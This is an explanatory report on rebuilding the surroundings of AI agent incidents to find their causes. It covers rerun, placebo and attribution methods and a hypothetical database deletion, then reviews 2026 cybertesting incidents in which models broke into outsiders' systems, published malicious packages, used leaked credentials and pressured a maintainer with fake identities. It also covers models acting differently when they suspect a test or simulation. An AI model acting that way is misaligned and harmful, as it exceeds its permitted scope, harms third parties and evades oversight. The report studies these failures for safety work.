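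Repairing a reconstruction to fit the log doesn't always improve it. In a smaller comparison, the full repair process raised the mean score from 0.53 to 0.82 for sessions that started with low scores, but lowered it from 0.99 to 0.93 for those that started with high ones. Shi and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that further repair can do harm. Some of the change in both groups may be chance, because they grouped the sessions by their earlier scores, and extreme scores tend to move towards the average when measured again. Either way, it makes sense to keep the earlier version and compare it with the repaired one.

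Repeating the recorded actions doesn't always restore the original state. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a study of how phone agents recover from mistakes, repeated the recorded actions in 80 cases and reached the original error in 65. The other 15 failed mainly because earlier tasks had left something behind on the original phone. The researchers rebuilt those states by hand and changed a few details in the agent's history to match. An incident report should list any such changes, because they alter what the agent reads.

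Records that the agent never touched can provide a more independent check. If the checkout servers' logs show eleven connections to crm-2 at 14:05, the restored database should show eleven too. The network settings should send the monitor to the old address. Investigators can list such facts before they build the copy and have someone else check the copy against the list afterwards.

The outcome of the original run is also evidence, though only a single observation. If the restored agent never deletes crm-2 in 20 continuations, either the deletion was a rare event or the reconstruction lacks something that led to it. If the true deletion rate in the restored world were above about 14%, the chance of seeing no deletions in 20 runs would be below 5%. More continuations would narrow the estimate of that rate, but they couldn't show whether the rate was the same in the original world.

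## How does an imperfect reconstruction point to the wrong cause?

Investigators can rarely reconstruct the outside world perfectly, so they need to know which mismatches could change their conclusion. A wrong timestamp may make no difference, but a missing setting can lead them to blame the model for a fault in the monitor. The rates for crm-2 in this section are illustrative. We assume that in the retailer's real systems, the agent would delete the database in 60% of runs with the false "unused" report and in 10% of runs with a correct one. The false report therefore raises the deletion rate by 50 percentage points.

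### A cause that some reruns lack

The monitoring service might run on two machines, only one of which still has crm-2's old address in memory. If investigators rebuild both and each query goes to one of them at random, only half of the reruns contain the false report. The deletion rate in that group is then

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

Reruns with a correct report still end in deletion 10% of the time, so the measured effect is 25 percentage points, half the true effect. In general, if a fraction q of the reruns contains the cause, the measured effect is q times the true effect.

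With 20 reruns in each group, the true rates would give about 12 deletions in one group and 2 in the other, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. The diluted rates would give about 7 and 2, a difference too small for a standard test to rule out chance. Investigators might then dismiss the monitor as an explanation and decide that the model was reckless.

Investigators can catch this error by checking which report the agent received in each rerun. If it received the false one in half of them, dividing the measured 25 points by 0.5 gives the true effect of 50 points. The correction fails if the same fault also changed something else that the agent reacts to, such as how long the report took to arrive. If investigators know only that at least half of the reruns contained the false report, they can say the true effect is between 25 and 50 points.

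### Information from after the incident

While cleaning up, the retailer's engineers might add a file called "crm-2-is-live-do-not-delete" to the folder with the server configuration. If investigators copy the folder the next day, their copy includes the warning. In 20 reruns, the agent lists the folder every time and deletes the database six times.

In those six transcripts, the agent deletes a live database despite a warning that the original agent never had. They make it look as if the original agent knew that crm-2 was in use and deleted it anyway, when in fact it did not know. The retailer might then switch to another model and leave the faulty monitor in place. In the other 14 reruns, the agent spares the database because of the file, so the deletion rate falls to 30% and the incident looks more like bad luck than it was.

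Other traces of the clean-up, such as a chat message about the outage, can have the same effect. Investigators can list every change to files, settings and messages after the deletion at 14:07:31 and undo those changes in the copy. If they can't tell when a file appeared, they can run the agent with and without it.

A simulated person can also reflect information from later in the original session. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* describes how this happens when the simulator's instructions are based on a record of the whole session. The user's annoyance with the original agent can become a permanent trait, so the simulated user keeps complaining even when a new agent does the work properly. At the retailer, if the colleague's profile draws on messages she sent after the deletion, the simulated colleague might distrust the agent and refuse permission.

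### Details that reveal the simulation

An agent could infer that it is in a test from a server named "crm-2-restored" or a shop where no new orders arrive. It may then act more carefully because it expects somebody to grade it, or less carefully because it thinks no real customer can be hurt. Such beliefs clearly mattered in the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

In the next table, 40% of the rerun agents notice the imitation, and the others delete crm-2 at the true rate of 60%.

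| How the agents that notice behave | Their deletion rate | Overall deletion rate |
|---|---|---|
| All become more careful | 10% | 40% |
| All become less careful | 90% | 72% |
| Half become more careful, half less | 50% | 56% |

The mixed case is the hardest to detect. A 56% deletion rate is so close to 60% that the reconstruction would seem sound to someone comparing the rates, even though two in five agents were reacting to the test.

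A cue that appears in only one group of reruns is worse, because its effect looks like the effect of the edit. If an investigator types the corrected monitor report by hand and gets the layout slightly wrong, the agent might spare crm-2 because of the eleven connections or because the report looks fake. Searching the agent's reasoning for words like "test" helps, but an agent can react to a cue without writing about it.

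### Imitations that add or remove the cause

A language model that imitates the monitoring service from its documentation has no basis for reproducing an undocumented fault. If it is told that the checkout servers use crm-2, it will probably report their connections correctly. The fault that caused the incident is then missing from every rerun, and the agent leaves the database alone 90% of the time.

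The opposite error can occur when the monitor worked correctly but the agent misread its report. If the imitation monitor returns zero connections for every database, the reruns will show an agent misled by a false report, and investigators will blame the vendor for the model's mistake.

Stand-ins for people can change the apparent cause in the same two ways, and scores for how realistic they are may not expose the problem. *On Evaluating User Simulators* tested this by deliberately putting ten kinds of fault into simulated users. None of four existing sets of measures detected more than six of the ten, and none detected a simulated user who favoured one agent. Some scores were higher for faulty users than for sound ones. When simulated users had instructions to approve broken work, the best measure from one set, VISTA, rated them above the sound ones about 99% of the time. An investigator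 who used that score to choose a stand-in for a colleague might pick one that approves every deletion. The paper's own measures detected all ten faults, though the same researchers had chosen the faults.

### Incidents that nobody can replay

Even if every rerun is accurate, a collection of them can give a false picture of why incidents happen. For example, 60 of 100 incidents might have a cause in the environment and the other 40 a cause in the model.

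| Cause | Incidents | Share that investigators can replay | Replayed incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 60 | 40% | 24 |
| Model | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 60% | 60 |

The environment caused 60% of all the incidents but only 24 of the 60 replayed ones, or 40%. It is plausible that incidents with environmental causes are replayed less often, because they often involve outside services and people. The deletion of crm-2 depended on a vendor's fault and a colleague's reply, so it might well be among the incidents that were not replayed. Replaying an incident in which the agent misread a correct price list might require only the log and the model.

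Investigators can't adjust for the different replay rates without knowing the causes of the incidents they couldn't replay. They can still give a range for the environmental share, from 24% if the model caused all 40 of those incidents to 64% if the environment did.

Real replay studies show similarly uneven coverage. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed customer-service tasks to find the agent's action that made the correct final database unreachable. They found such an action in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing. The rate was about 2% for retail tasks and nearly 40% for airline tasks, so a study of only the confirmed cases would mainly cover airline tasks.

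Requiring an agent to fail consistently also excludes incidents. Canale and Soulis kept 103 of 143 candidate runs and dropped the rest because they didn't end the same way often enough when restarted. They also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, but 210 attempts produced only three that recurred, and none passed the final check. If an agent would delete crm-2 only one time in ten, this kind of filter would remove the incident. In the AppWorld audit, too, the runs that passed the full check were mostly short.

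It is also easy to leave out runs in which the agent recovers. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) describes a test in which researchers plant a fault in what a search agent reads and then let the agent continue live. The researchers keep the runs with recoveries because they show how resilient the agent is. If a study of false monitor reports included only the runs that ended in a deletion, every false report would appear to cause one.

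### What the agent remembers and what it changed

Sometimes the suspected cause is the agent's own earlier mistake. In a variant of the crm-2 case, the agent tidies the labels on the retailer's databases at 13:40 and wrongly removes the "production" label from crm-2. At 14:07 it deletes crm-2.

An investigator can remove the relabelling from the agent's history but leave the label missing from the cloud account. This measures the direct effect of the agent reading about its mistake. Restoring the label as well measures the total effect, which includes the effect of the missing label. The deletion rates might be as follows.

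| | The history includes the relabelling | The history leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| The label is missing | 60%, as in the original run | 55% |
| The label is back | The history contradicts the world | 15% |

If p(h, w) is the deletion rate with history h and world w, and h′ and w′ are the versions without the mistake, then

direct effect = p(h, w) − p(h′, w) = 5 points,

total effect = p(h, w) − p(h′, w′) = 45 points.

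An investigator who edited only the history would conclude that the relabelling hardly mattered, although it accounted for three-quarters of the risk.

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, provide figures that separate the two effects for coding agents. They arranged 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, in which later bugs involve some of the same code as earlier ones. Seven models worked on them in three conditions:

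- In the reset condition, the code contains the correct fixes for all the earlier bugs, and the agent starts a new conversation.
- In the inherited condition, the code contains the agent's own earlier fixes, and it again starts a new conversation.
- In the memory condition, the agent inherits its own fixes and also keeps its earlier conversation.

The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs after a reset, 36.5% when they worked in inherited code, and 36.9% when they also had memory. The next table shows the reported rates for chains of three bugs, averaged over the seven models.

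| Condition | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| Inherited | 56% | 35% | 22% |
| Inherited with memory | 55% | 35% | 23% |

All three conditions start from the same code on the first bug, and their success rates there are almost equal, so the later gap can't come from a general difference in how the experiment ran. The later bugs aren't harder in themselves either, since agents did slightly better on them after a reset.

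With the inherited code held fixed, adding the old conversation changed the average success rate by 0.4 points. Replacing the inherited code with correct code changed it by 22.4 points. The inherited files therefore caused almost all of the harm, and an investigator who edited only the conversation would have missed the cause. GPT-5.5 was an exception. Its success rate rose from 42.2% to 46.8% when it kept the conversation.

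Jin and colleagues also looked for the source of individual failures. Of 663 failures on later bugs in inherited code, 318 (48%) disappeared after a reset, and they call these chain errors. The share was 43% for second bugs and 52% for third bugs. Some of these failures probably disappeared by chance, because a model can fail a task once and pass it the next time, and the definition doesn't account for that. When they could trace a chain error to one shared file, the earlier fix had usually left something out, and such omissions outnumbered excessive edits by about nine to one. Omissions are hard to investigate by editing a transcript, because there is no step to remove.

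The reset undoes mistakes and also supplies correct fixes and their tests, so the 22.4 points measure the gap between the agent's work and a perfect predecessor's. The equivalent for crm-2 would be to compare the original run with one in which somebody had corrected every label, but investigators need to know what would have happened if the agent had left the labels alone.

### Errors that both groups share

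An imperfect reconstruction can distort the difference in deletion rates between two groups of reruns, even though both groups run in the same reconstructed world. Subtracting one rate from the other removes the error only if the error changes both rates by the same amount.

This works if the error adds about the same number of points to each rate. Suppose a leftover script on the restored server deletes crm-2 in 5% of runs, whatever the agent does. The rates rise from 60% to 62% and from 10% to 14.5%, so the difference is 47.5 points, close to the true 50. Starting both groups from the same restored copy makes this comparison more reliable. But as Pakhomov and Nijkamp note, only a live-versus-restored control connects the result to the original run.

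Subtraction doesn't work if the error changes how strongly the suspected cause acts. Let z stand for some condition in the real world, such as how the colleague responds to requests, and z′ for the same condition in the reconstruction. The experiment measures

p(false report, z′) − p(correct report, z′),

which equals the true effect only if the switch from z to z′ shifts both rates by the same amount. The next table assumes that the agent never deletes anything without approval.

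| The colleague in the reconstruction | Deletions with the false report | Deletions with a correct report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always approves, as in the real world | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Approves half the time | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| Always objects | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The apparent effect can fall to zero even though both groups have the same inaccurately reconstructed colleague. In the middle row, the false report still makes deletion six times as likely, so the error changes the difference between the groups but not the ratio. Investigators therefore need to know how an error affects the results before they can say whether their comparison removes it.

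A shared error can even reverse a result. Naagarajan and Streif compared two ways of detecting failed runs, one based on the conversation's text and the other on the agent's internal activations. They scored each by the chance that it rates a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When GPT-4o simulated the customer, the text method scored 0.805 and the activation method 0.781. When a local open model simulated the customer, the text method scored 0.547 and the activation method 0.810. Each comparison used the same simulated customer for both methods, but changing that customer changed which method scored higher.

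To test whether an error interacts with the cause, investigators can change the doubtful part and repeat the whole comparison. For crm-2, they would compare the two monitor reports once with a colleague who approves and once with a colleague who objects. Detecting a difference between the two effects takes about four times as many reruns as detecting a single effect of that size.

### Unedited and placebo reruns

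Luan and colleagues call a repair stochastic if the agent succeeds only because it tried again, and causal if the correction made the difference. Canale and Soulis remove stochastic repairs by subtracting the success rate of placebo reruns, in which the agent repeats its own action. Their restarts from random steps succeeded 27.7% of the time, but subtracting the placebo rate left −0.6 points, which is no better than chance.

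The corrections that DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed led to success in 53.2% of continuations, compared with 45.5% for those from Claude Opus 5.5. After Canale and Soulis subtracted the placebo, the two models scored 42.3 and 42.9 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost its lead because it had tended to intervene at steps from which the agent would more often have recovered anyway.

In one of Canale and Soulis's cases, the agent issued a refund at step 42 and then sent the customer an incomplete email at step 43. Seven of the 13 models corrected the email, and each correction succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo at that step. Another model changed the refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed. The placebo at step 42, which repeated the original refund, succeeded in three of five because the agent then wrote a new email. Without that placebo, the changed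 refund would have seemed to have no effect, when it made things worse.

An edit to the history needs a placebo too, because any change to the text might affect the agent. For crm-2, investigators could rewrite the monitor's report in the same style as their corrected version but keep the false count of zero connections. If this alone lowers the deletion rate from 60% to 45%, 15 of the 50 points may come from the rewriting rather than the corrected count.

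A placebo must leave out the ingredient under test, which can be difficult. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why small models repeat a tool call that has just failed. As a placebo, the experiment showed the model a different failed call in place of the original. This removed most of the effect, so the presence of a failed call alone couldn't explain the repetition. Some of the effect remained, but the substitute shared most of its wording with the original call, so the placebo still contained some of the text the model might copy.

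The source of a message also has to stay the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that moved identical wrong claims from a model's own reasoning to a user's message, a tool's output or a memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claims more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. An investigator who uses a user's message instead of the monitor's reply to tell the agent about the eleven connections would be testing the change of source as well as the number.

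#### Finding the step that mattered

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, uses unedited reruns to find the step at which an agent became committed to a bad outcome. It keeps all the actions before a chosen step, has the model choose that step again from the same history, and lets the run continue. Because the model also makes every later choice again, rerunning from an irrelevant step can still prevent the bad outcome. In crm-2, the price list is irrelevant, but rerunning from the step where the agent reads it might prevent the deletion in 42% of cases, because the agent may later ask its colleague a better question. Rerunning from that question might prevent the deletion in 40% of cases, and rerunning from the delete command in 1%. Shah therefore picks the latest step with an effect clearly above zero, which here is the question to the colleague.

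A failure can also require two causes together, such as the false report and the approval. Shah tested this with a simple artificial model in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. Each step goes wrong again in 30% of redraws. Redrawing one step while the other stays bad lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, so each step seems to account for 70 percentage points. Redrawing both lowers the rate to 9%, a drop of 91 points rather than 140, so adding the separate effects counts some of the risk twice.

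The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages a step's contribution over both orders of redrawing. For each step this gives

(0.70 + 0.21)/2 = 0.455,

where 0.21 is the further drop from 30% to 9%. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45. This shows that the calculation works when the true answer is known, but Shah validated the method only on artificial models, and it doesn't cover real tools with side effects.

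A successful correction also doesn't prove where a failure began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund can rescue the run, and their score accepts both corrections. Similarly, blocking the delete command would have saved crm-2 no matter why the agent issued it.

### Ranges and unknown causes

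When investigators can't tell which of several reconstructions is right, they can run the comparison in each and report the range. With three plausible versions of the colleague, the false report might appear to raise the chance of deletion by 22, 38 and 51 points. The range of 22 to 51 is a more accurate summary than the average of 37, because nobody has shown that the three versions are equally likely. If the effect is positive in all three, investigators can conclude that the report made deletion more likely without choosing between them.

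The range covers only the possibilities somebody thought to build. Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results for several models of the user, but those models may share a bias, such as being too cooperative. Zhou and colleagues accept that agreement between simulators can raise confidence in a result, but say that claims about real users still need to be checked with people.

Sometimes the cause remains unknown. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not determine which kind of source most often leads agents into unsafe actions in ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs in which some tasks contain malicious content. Responses from online services delivered that content in 84.9% of the unsafe runs, but they were also the route in 84.6% of the tasks that could be classified, so the high share doesn't show that this source is riskier than others.

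Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tried to find the moment when the agent first read the malicious content. They succeeded in 96.65% of runs with service responses but only 69.31% of runs with local files, so a comparison of the two groups would partly reflect which runs they could trace. Before calculating any results, they had set a minimum of 70% for each group. The local-file group fell short by 17 runs out of 2,460, so they declared the comparison impossible to evaluate.

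By contrast, Naagarajan and Streif labeled a decisive step for every failure. If replay found none, they used the point at which the agent gave up, which by construction comes near the end. A rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, then agreed with the labels in 67% to 96% of cases. On the failures where replay confirmed a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

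The retailer's investigators could set similar limits before they start. They might report the cause as unknown if the effect of the false report changes direction between plausible reconstructions, or if they can't establish how many reruns included the false report. The retailer needn't wait to correct the monitor's address and require a manager's approval for deletions, even if nobody can tell which change would have saved crm-2.

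## How were the worlds of the 2026 incidents rebuilt, and what did that limit?

Anthropic and AISI had detailed transcripts of the attacks that AI agents carried out during their cybersecurity tests in 2026. They couldn't rerun the agents in the original surroundings because a second attack might have harmed the real companies and people there, so both used language models to imitate the outside world.

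### The incidents

Each agent was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. In Anthropic's tests, the instructions stated that the agent had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic describes four incidents:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, failed to abort the exercise and broke into a third party's machine.
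- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one in the exercise because their names were nearly identical. It downloaded user data and deleted an account. Four separate runs attacked this company.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.
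- An internal research model lost its target partway through the exercise and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. It tested seven models in 122 runs, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

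### Continuing a real transcript

To find out what had led to a harmful action, Anthropic cut the transcript shortly before that action, edited something the model had read and let the model continue. In longer continuations, a Claude model invented all new tool outputs. Apart from the edit, the history before the cut still came from the original run, so the model could read the real internet's earlier responses.

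One set of continuations began as Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package, and lasted five turns. With no edits, the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of them. The original decision could therefore easily have gone the other way at that step, although the model might have returned to the plan later. With added signs that the network was real, such as details of security certificates, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%.

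After reading a blunt statement in a tool output that the host was live on the public internet, the model abandoned its original plan every time, but in 22% of these continuations it looked for a simulated place to publish the package. A reminder to leave all other systems alone stopped the model in 90% of continuations when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

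For the research model, the continuations began where it had originally recognised the real company. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of them. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of backing off in every ten actions, it would do so within 100 actions 43% of the time, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. Replacing the company's name with a fictional one lowered the ten-action rate to zero. Starting the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real raised it to 100%. A neutral opening, used as a placebo, resulted in a rate of 14%, so part of the effect may come from inserting any text at all.

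Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence. In the unedited continuations, it acted against the real company 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate, which was 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and the remaining actions were mostly page views and other reads. A direct note from the operator lowered it to zero.

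These comparisons are the most useful part of Anthropic's evidence because the edited and unedited continuations share most of their history. But Anthropic notes that the edits and imitated outputs may have made the models behave unusually, and that a model may continue an attack partly because its history already contains harmful steps. Language models also graded the results, and Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than absolute rates.

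### Details that a rerun could lose

Several of the incidents depended on small faults in the outside world. An engineer preparing a clean copy of the exercise might easily fix these faults without noticing.

| What the agent faced | What it did | How a rerun could lose the detail |
|---|---|---|
| The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | The research model searched for it elsewhere on the internet | A shorter run, or a fresh machine, would keep the target available |
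| The target was unreachable because Opus 4.6 had given it another machine's address | Opus 4.6 looked for other ways in | Restarting the target might restore its own address |
| The abort command didn't work | Opus 4.6 carried on after trying to stop | A newer harness might have a working command |
| The real company's user list contained names such as "ctf@example.com" | Opus 4.7 found them during its attack | A backup from before the first intrusion wouldn't contain them |
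| An earlier agent had left messages and accounts on GitHub | Later agents in AISI's tests found and used them | AISI and GitHub removed these traces after the incident |

The abort command probably mattered a lot. Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times. Anthropic didn't rerun that incident, but it did change the research model's instructions to let it end the exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then gave up within four turns in every continuation that started where it found its target dead. In continuations that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. A rerun with a working exit might therefore make a model look much safer than it was in the incident. The promise of no penalty may also have helped, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the command.

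Anthropic suspects that other AI instances left the odd names in the company's user list. The names could have come from one of the other three runs or from somebody else's agent. An agent looking for a link between the company and the exercise could have taken a user called "ctf" for that link. Late in the run, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the exercise's creator had added a user to the database as the flag. Continuing the run with and without the odd names would show whether they made that conclusion more likely.

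The real internet also showed the research model some misleading signs that it was simulated. A well-known public storage folder was missing, and some replies arrived faster than seemed possible. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model concluded 75% of the time that the internet was simulated. When it saw only clear evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real targets, but it always began to look for others that might be simulated. A reconstruction without the odd replies would have removed part of the cause of the model's behavior.

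In some runs of UK AISI's exercise, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. A rerun with corrected instructions would test an easier situation. But the faulty instructions can't fully explain the agent's behaviour, because UK AISI found the same behaviour in some runs with correct instructions.

### Anthropic's full simulations

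Continuing a transcript shows how a model behaves after a particular history, but not how often it would reach that point. Anthropic therefore also ran simulations that started at the beginning of an exercise. A language model acting as an automated auditor generated the network, the websites and the people, along with their responses to the tested model's actions. The exercises had no solution within the stated scope.

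Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. These actions included faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malware and breaking into an outsider's system.

Anthropic treats these rates with caution because the auditor actively tried to draw out bad behaviour, and because nobody knows how often real tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear permission. A fixed environment would probably produce lower rates. The results also depend on how the auditor works, so Anthropic doesn't rely on the exact ranking of the models. The two-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could easily be due to chance.

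The most important reason is that the model treated something as fake in every run with severe harm. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people as bots or actors. Both conclusions were correct, since a language model was writing the people's messages. If those messages sounded artificial, the model had good grounds for its conclusion that Mythos 5 lacked in the original incident.

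Anthropic also built a simplified version of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The model could find notes from other agents explaining the attack, but no other agents were running. None of Anthropic's eight production models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks attacked in 38% of runs. This suggests that such training can make an attack more likely, but it is weak evidence about why OpenAI's agents attacked, because those agents were different models and could exchange messages with hundreds of other running agents.

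### AISI's replica of its own incident

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, returned the model to the moment before it submitted the malicious code. They used the same software as the original evaluation to replace the long history with a summary, instead of loading the full transcript. They then edited the summary and let the model continue from it.

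A simulator without internet access produced the results of every command, including GitHub's pages and anything the maintainers did. The simulator was AISI's version of Petri, the auditing tool that Anthropic released, with Opus 5 writing the responses. It used facts from the original transcripts where it could. The maintainer's real refusal came after the restart point, so the model's new actions could lead to a quite different exchange.

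The experiment varied how clearly the summary showed that the maintainers were real people with no connection to the exercise. The researchers wrote 16 clarifications and tested summaries with every even number of them from 0 to 16. They ran each of ten models 25 times at each level, or 225 times in total, with up to 50 turns per run. The models continued the attack in 42% of all runs, counting those where they only prepared for an attack as well as those where they attempted or completed one.

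Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, which suggests a true rate of at least about 89%. The researchers then added a section stating that the maintainers were real and instructing the model not to attack them and to undo what it had already done. It still continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Separately, Järviniemi and colleagues stopped the model and asked it about the situation. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate didn't fall. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they gave similar answers. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap between answers and behaviour was clear for three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) when the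 researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

#### How close the replica was

Every run continued from an edited version of the incident. The agent's original summary called real people "personas" and used the word "sim", and the researchers replaced this language before every experiment, including the one with no clarifications. The edit makes the Mythos 5 finding more striking, because the model attacked even with accurate descriptions. But it also removed a possible cause, since an agent that reads "persona" in its own summary may accept it as an established fact. A run with the original wording would have helped to measure that effect.

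Making a new summary could also change the model's view of its situation. In the PyPI incident, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this possibility in nearly 0% of its answers before the second summary and about 40% just after it. AISI's restart could have caused a similar jump.

The clarifications also changed more than one thing. Some stated that the maintainers were real, while others removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation. One stated that attacking the project wouldn't help the agent find the flag. The experiment can show that Mythos 5 continued despite these changes, but the averages don't identify which clarification mattered to the models that stopped.

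To check realism, Järviniemi and colleagues made sure the clarifications didn't contradict each other and searched the models' reasoning for suspicions about the tool results. Mythos 5 considered whether the results were simulated in only 9% of runs. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis because it suspected a simulation too often. They also had Opus 5 review the tool results from the 25 Mythos 5 runs with all 16 clarifications. It found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one. These checks make it less likely that the simulator misled the model, but they don't test whether GitHub would have responded the same way.

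### A hundred invented scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a broader test with 100 invented exercises. Each began with a summary of many failed attempts, and Opus 5 simulated the environment from then on. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the share in which it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. For Mythos 5 and Opus 5, the figures on reasoning come from a separate set of 100 runs.

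| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |

These rates don't estimate how often the models would attack in ordinary capture-the-flag exercises. In AISI's real tests, Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned action of any kind in 9 of 43 runs (21%), but in the simulation it reached the most serious stage in 60% of runs. One likely reason is that every simulated run starts with an agent that has already failed many times.

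The choice of measure matters just as much. Opus 5 caused severe harm in 31% of Anthropic's simulations but tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% of AISI's. For Mythos 5.1, the figures were 33% and 0.3%. Anthropic counted a fake identity as severe harm, whereas the AISI figure covers only the final stage of an attack, and the scenarios also differed. In both tests, Mythos 5 was the worst of the models compared, and that finding is better supported than any single percentage.

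The simulator could also limit how far an attack went. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as trouble creating an account. A simulator that made accounts easier to create might have raised their completion rates. In 153 of 200 runs, Opus 4.8 also ran out of space for its long reasoning before reaching the turn limit, so its 8% rate may be too low.

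### When the agent is right about the simulation

Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated was false in the real incidents but is true in a simulation. Harmful behaviour in a simulation could therefore come from the same faulty reasoning, or from a correct inference that nobody can be hurt.

A simple formula shows why this matters. Let s be the share of runs in which a model concludes that its surroundings are simulated, hₛ its rate of harmful behaviour in those runs, and hᵣ its rate in the others. The overall rate is

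s·hₛ + (1 − s)·hᵣ.

In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm only when they said that the environment was simulated, so hᵣ was zero. Suppose that Mythos 5.1 said this in half of its runs. Since its overall rate of severe harm was 33%, hₛ would then be 66%. If it mistook 5% of real exercises for simulations, it would cause severe harm in about 3% of real exercises, rising to about 50% if it mistook 75% of them.

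A full simulation can't show which of these is closer to the truth, because it contains no real environment for the model to misjudge. Continuing a real transcript gives better evidence, since most of what the model reads came from the real internet.

One of AISI's experiments had the same problem. Järviniemi and colleagues gave models simulated tools and told them to investigate whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 never concluded that the maintainer was real, while the other models did so in most runs. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can say what a reasonable model should have concluded from simulated evidence, so Mythos 5's result is not clearly a failure.

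Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless argue that evaluators should treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model says that the setting is simulated. Models said the same during attacks on real people, and OpenAI found signs of this belief in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. A model's claim that it is in a simulation is therefore poor evidence that it has correctly recognised one. The researchers add that GPT-6 Astra's attacks broke the rules of its task even if it was right that the results were fabricated.

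This is a good reason not to dismiss the behaviour, but a rate measured in simulation still isn't a real-world rate. Anthropic is more cautious about its own rates, and regards a model's conclusion as less worrying if the simulator revealed that the environment wasn't real. It shares part of AISI's concern, though, because a model that considers aggressive actions acceptable in a simulation is dangerous if it can't reliably tell when it is in one.

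### Why newer models attacked less

A model may also attack less because it suspects an alignment test (a test of its conduct). Järviniemi and colleagues measured this suspicion separately from the belief that the surroundings are simulated. In their 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards about the scenario's purpose, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Newer Anthropic models suspected a test much more often, so the researchers can't tell whether these models attacked less because they were better aligned or because they recognised the test.

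Anthropic's September assessment puts more weight on training. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are deliberately impossible and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. To test the tasks' effect, it trained a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of training on a wider range of them. The copy's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1.

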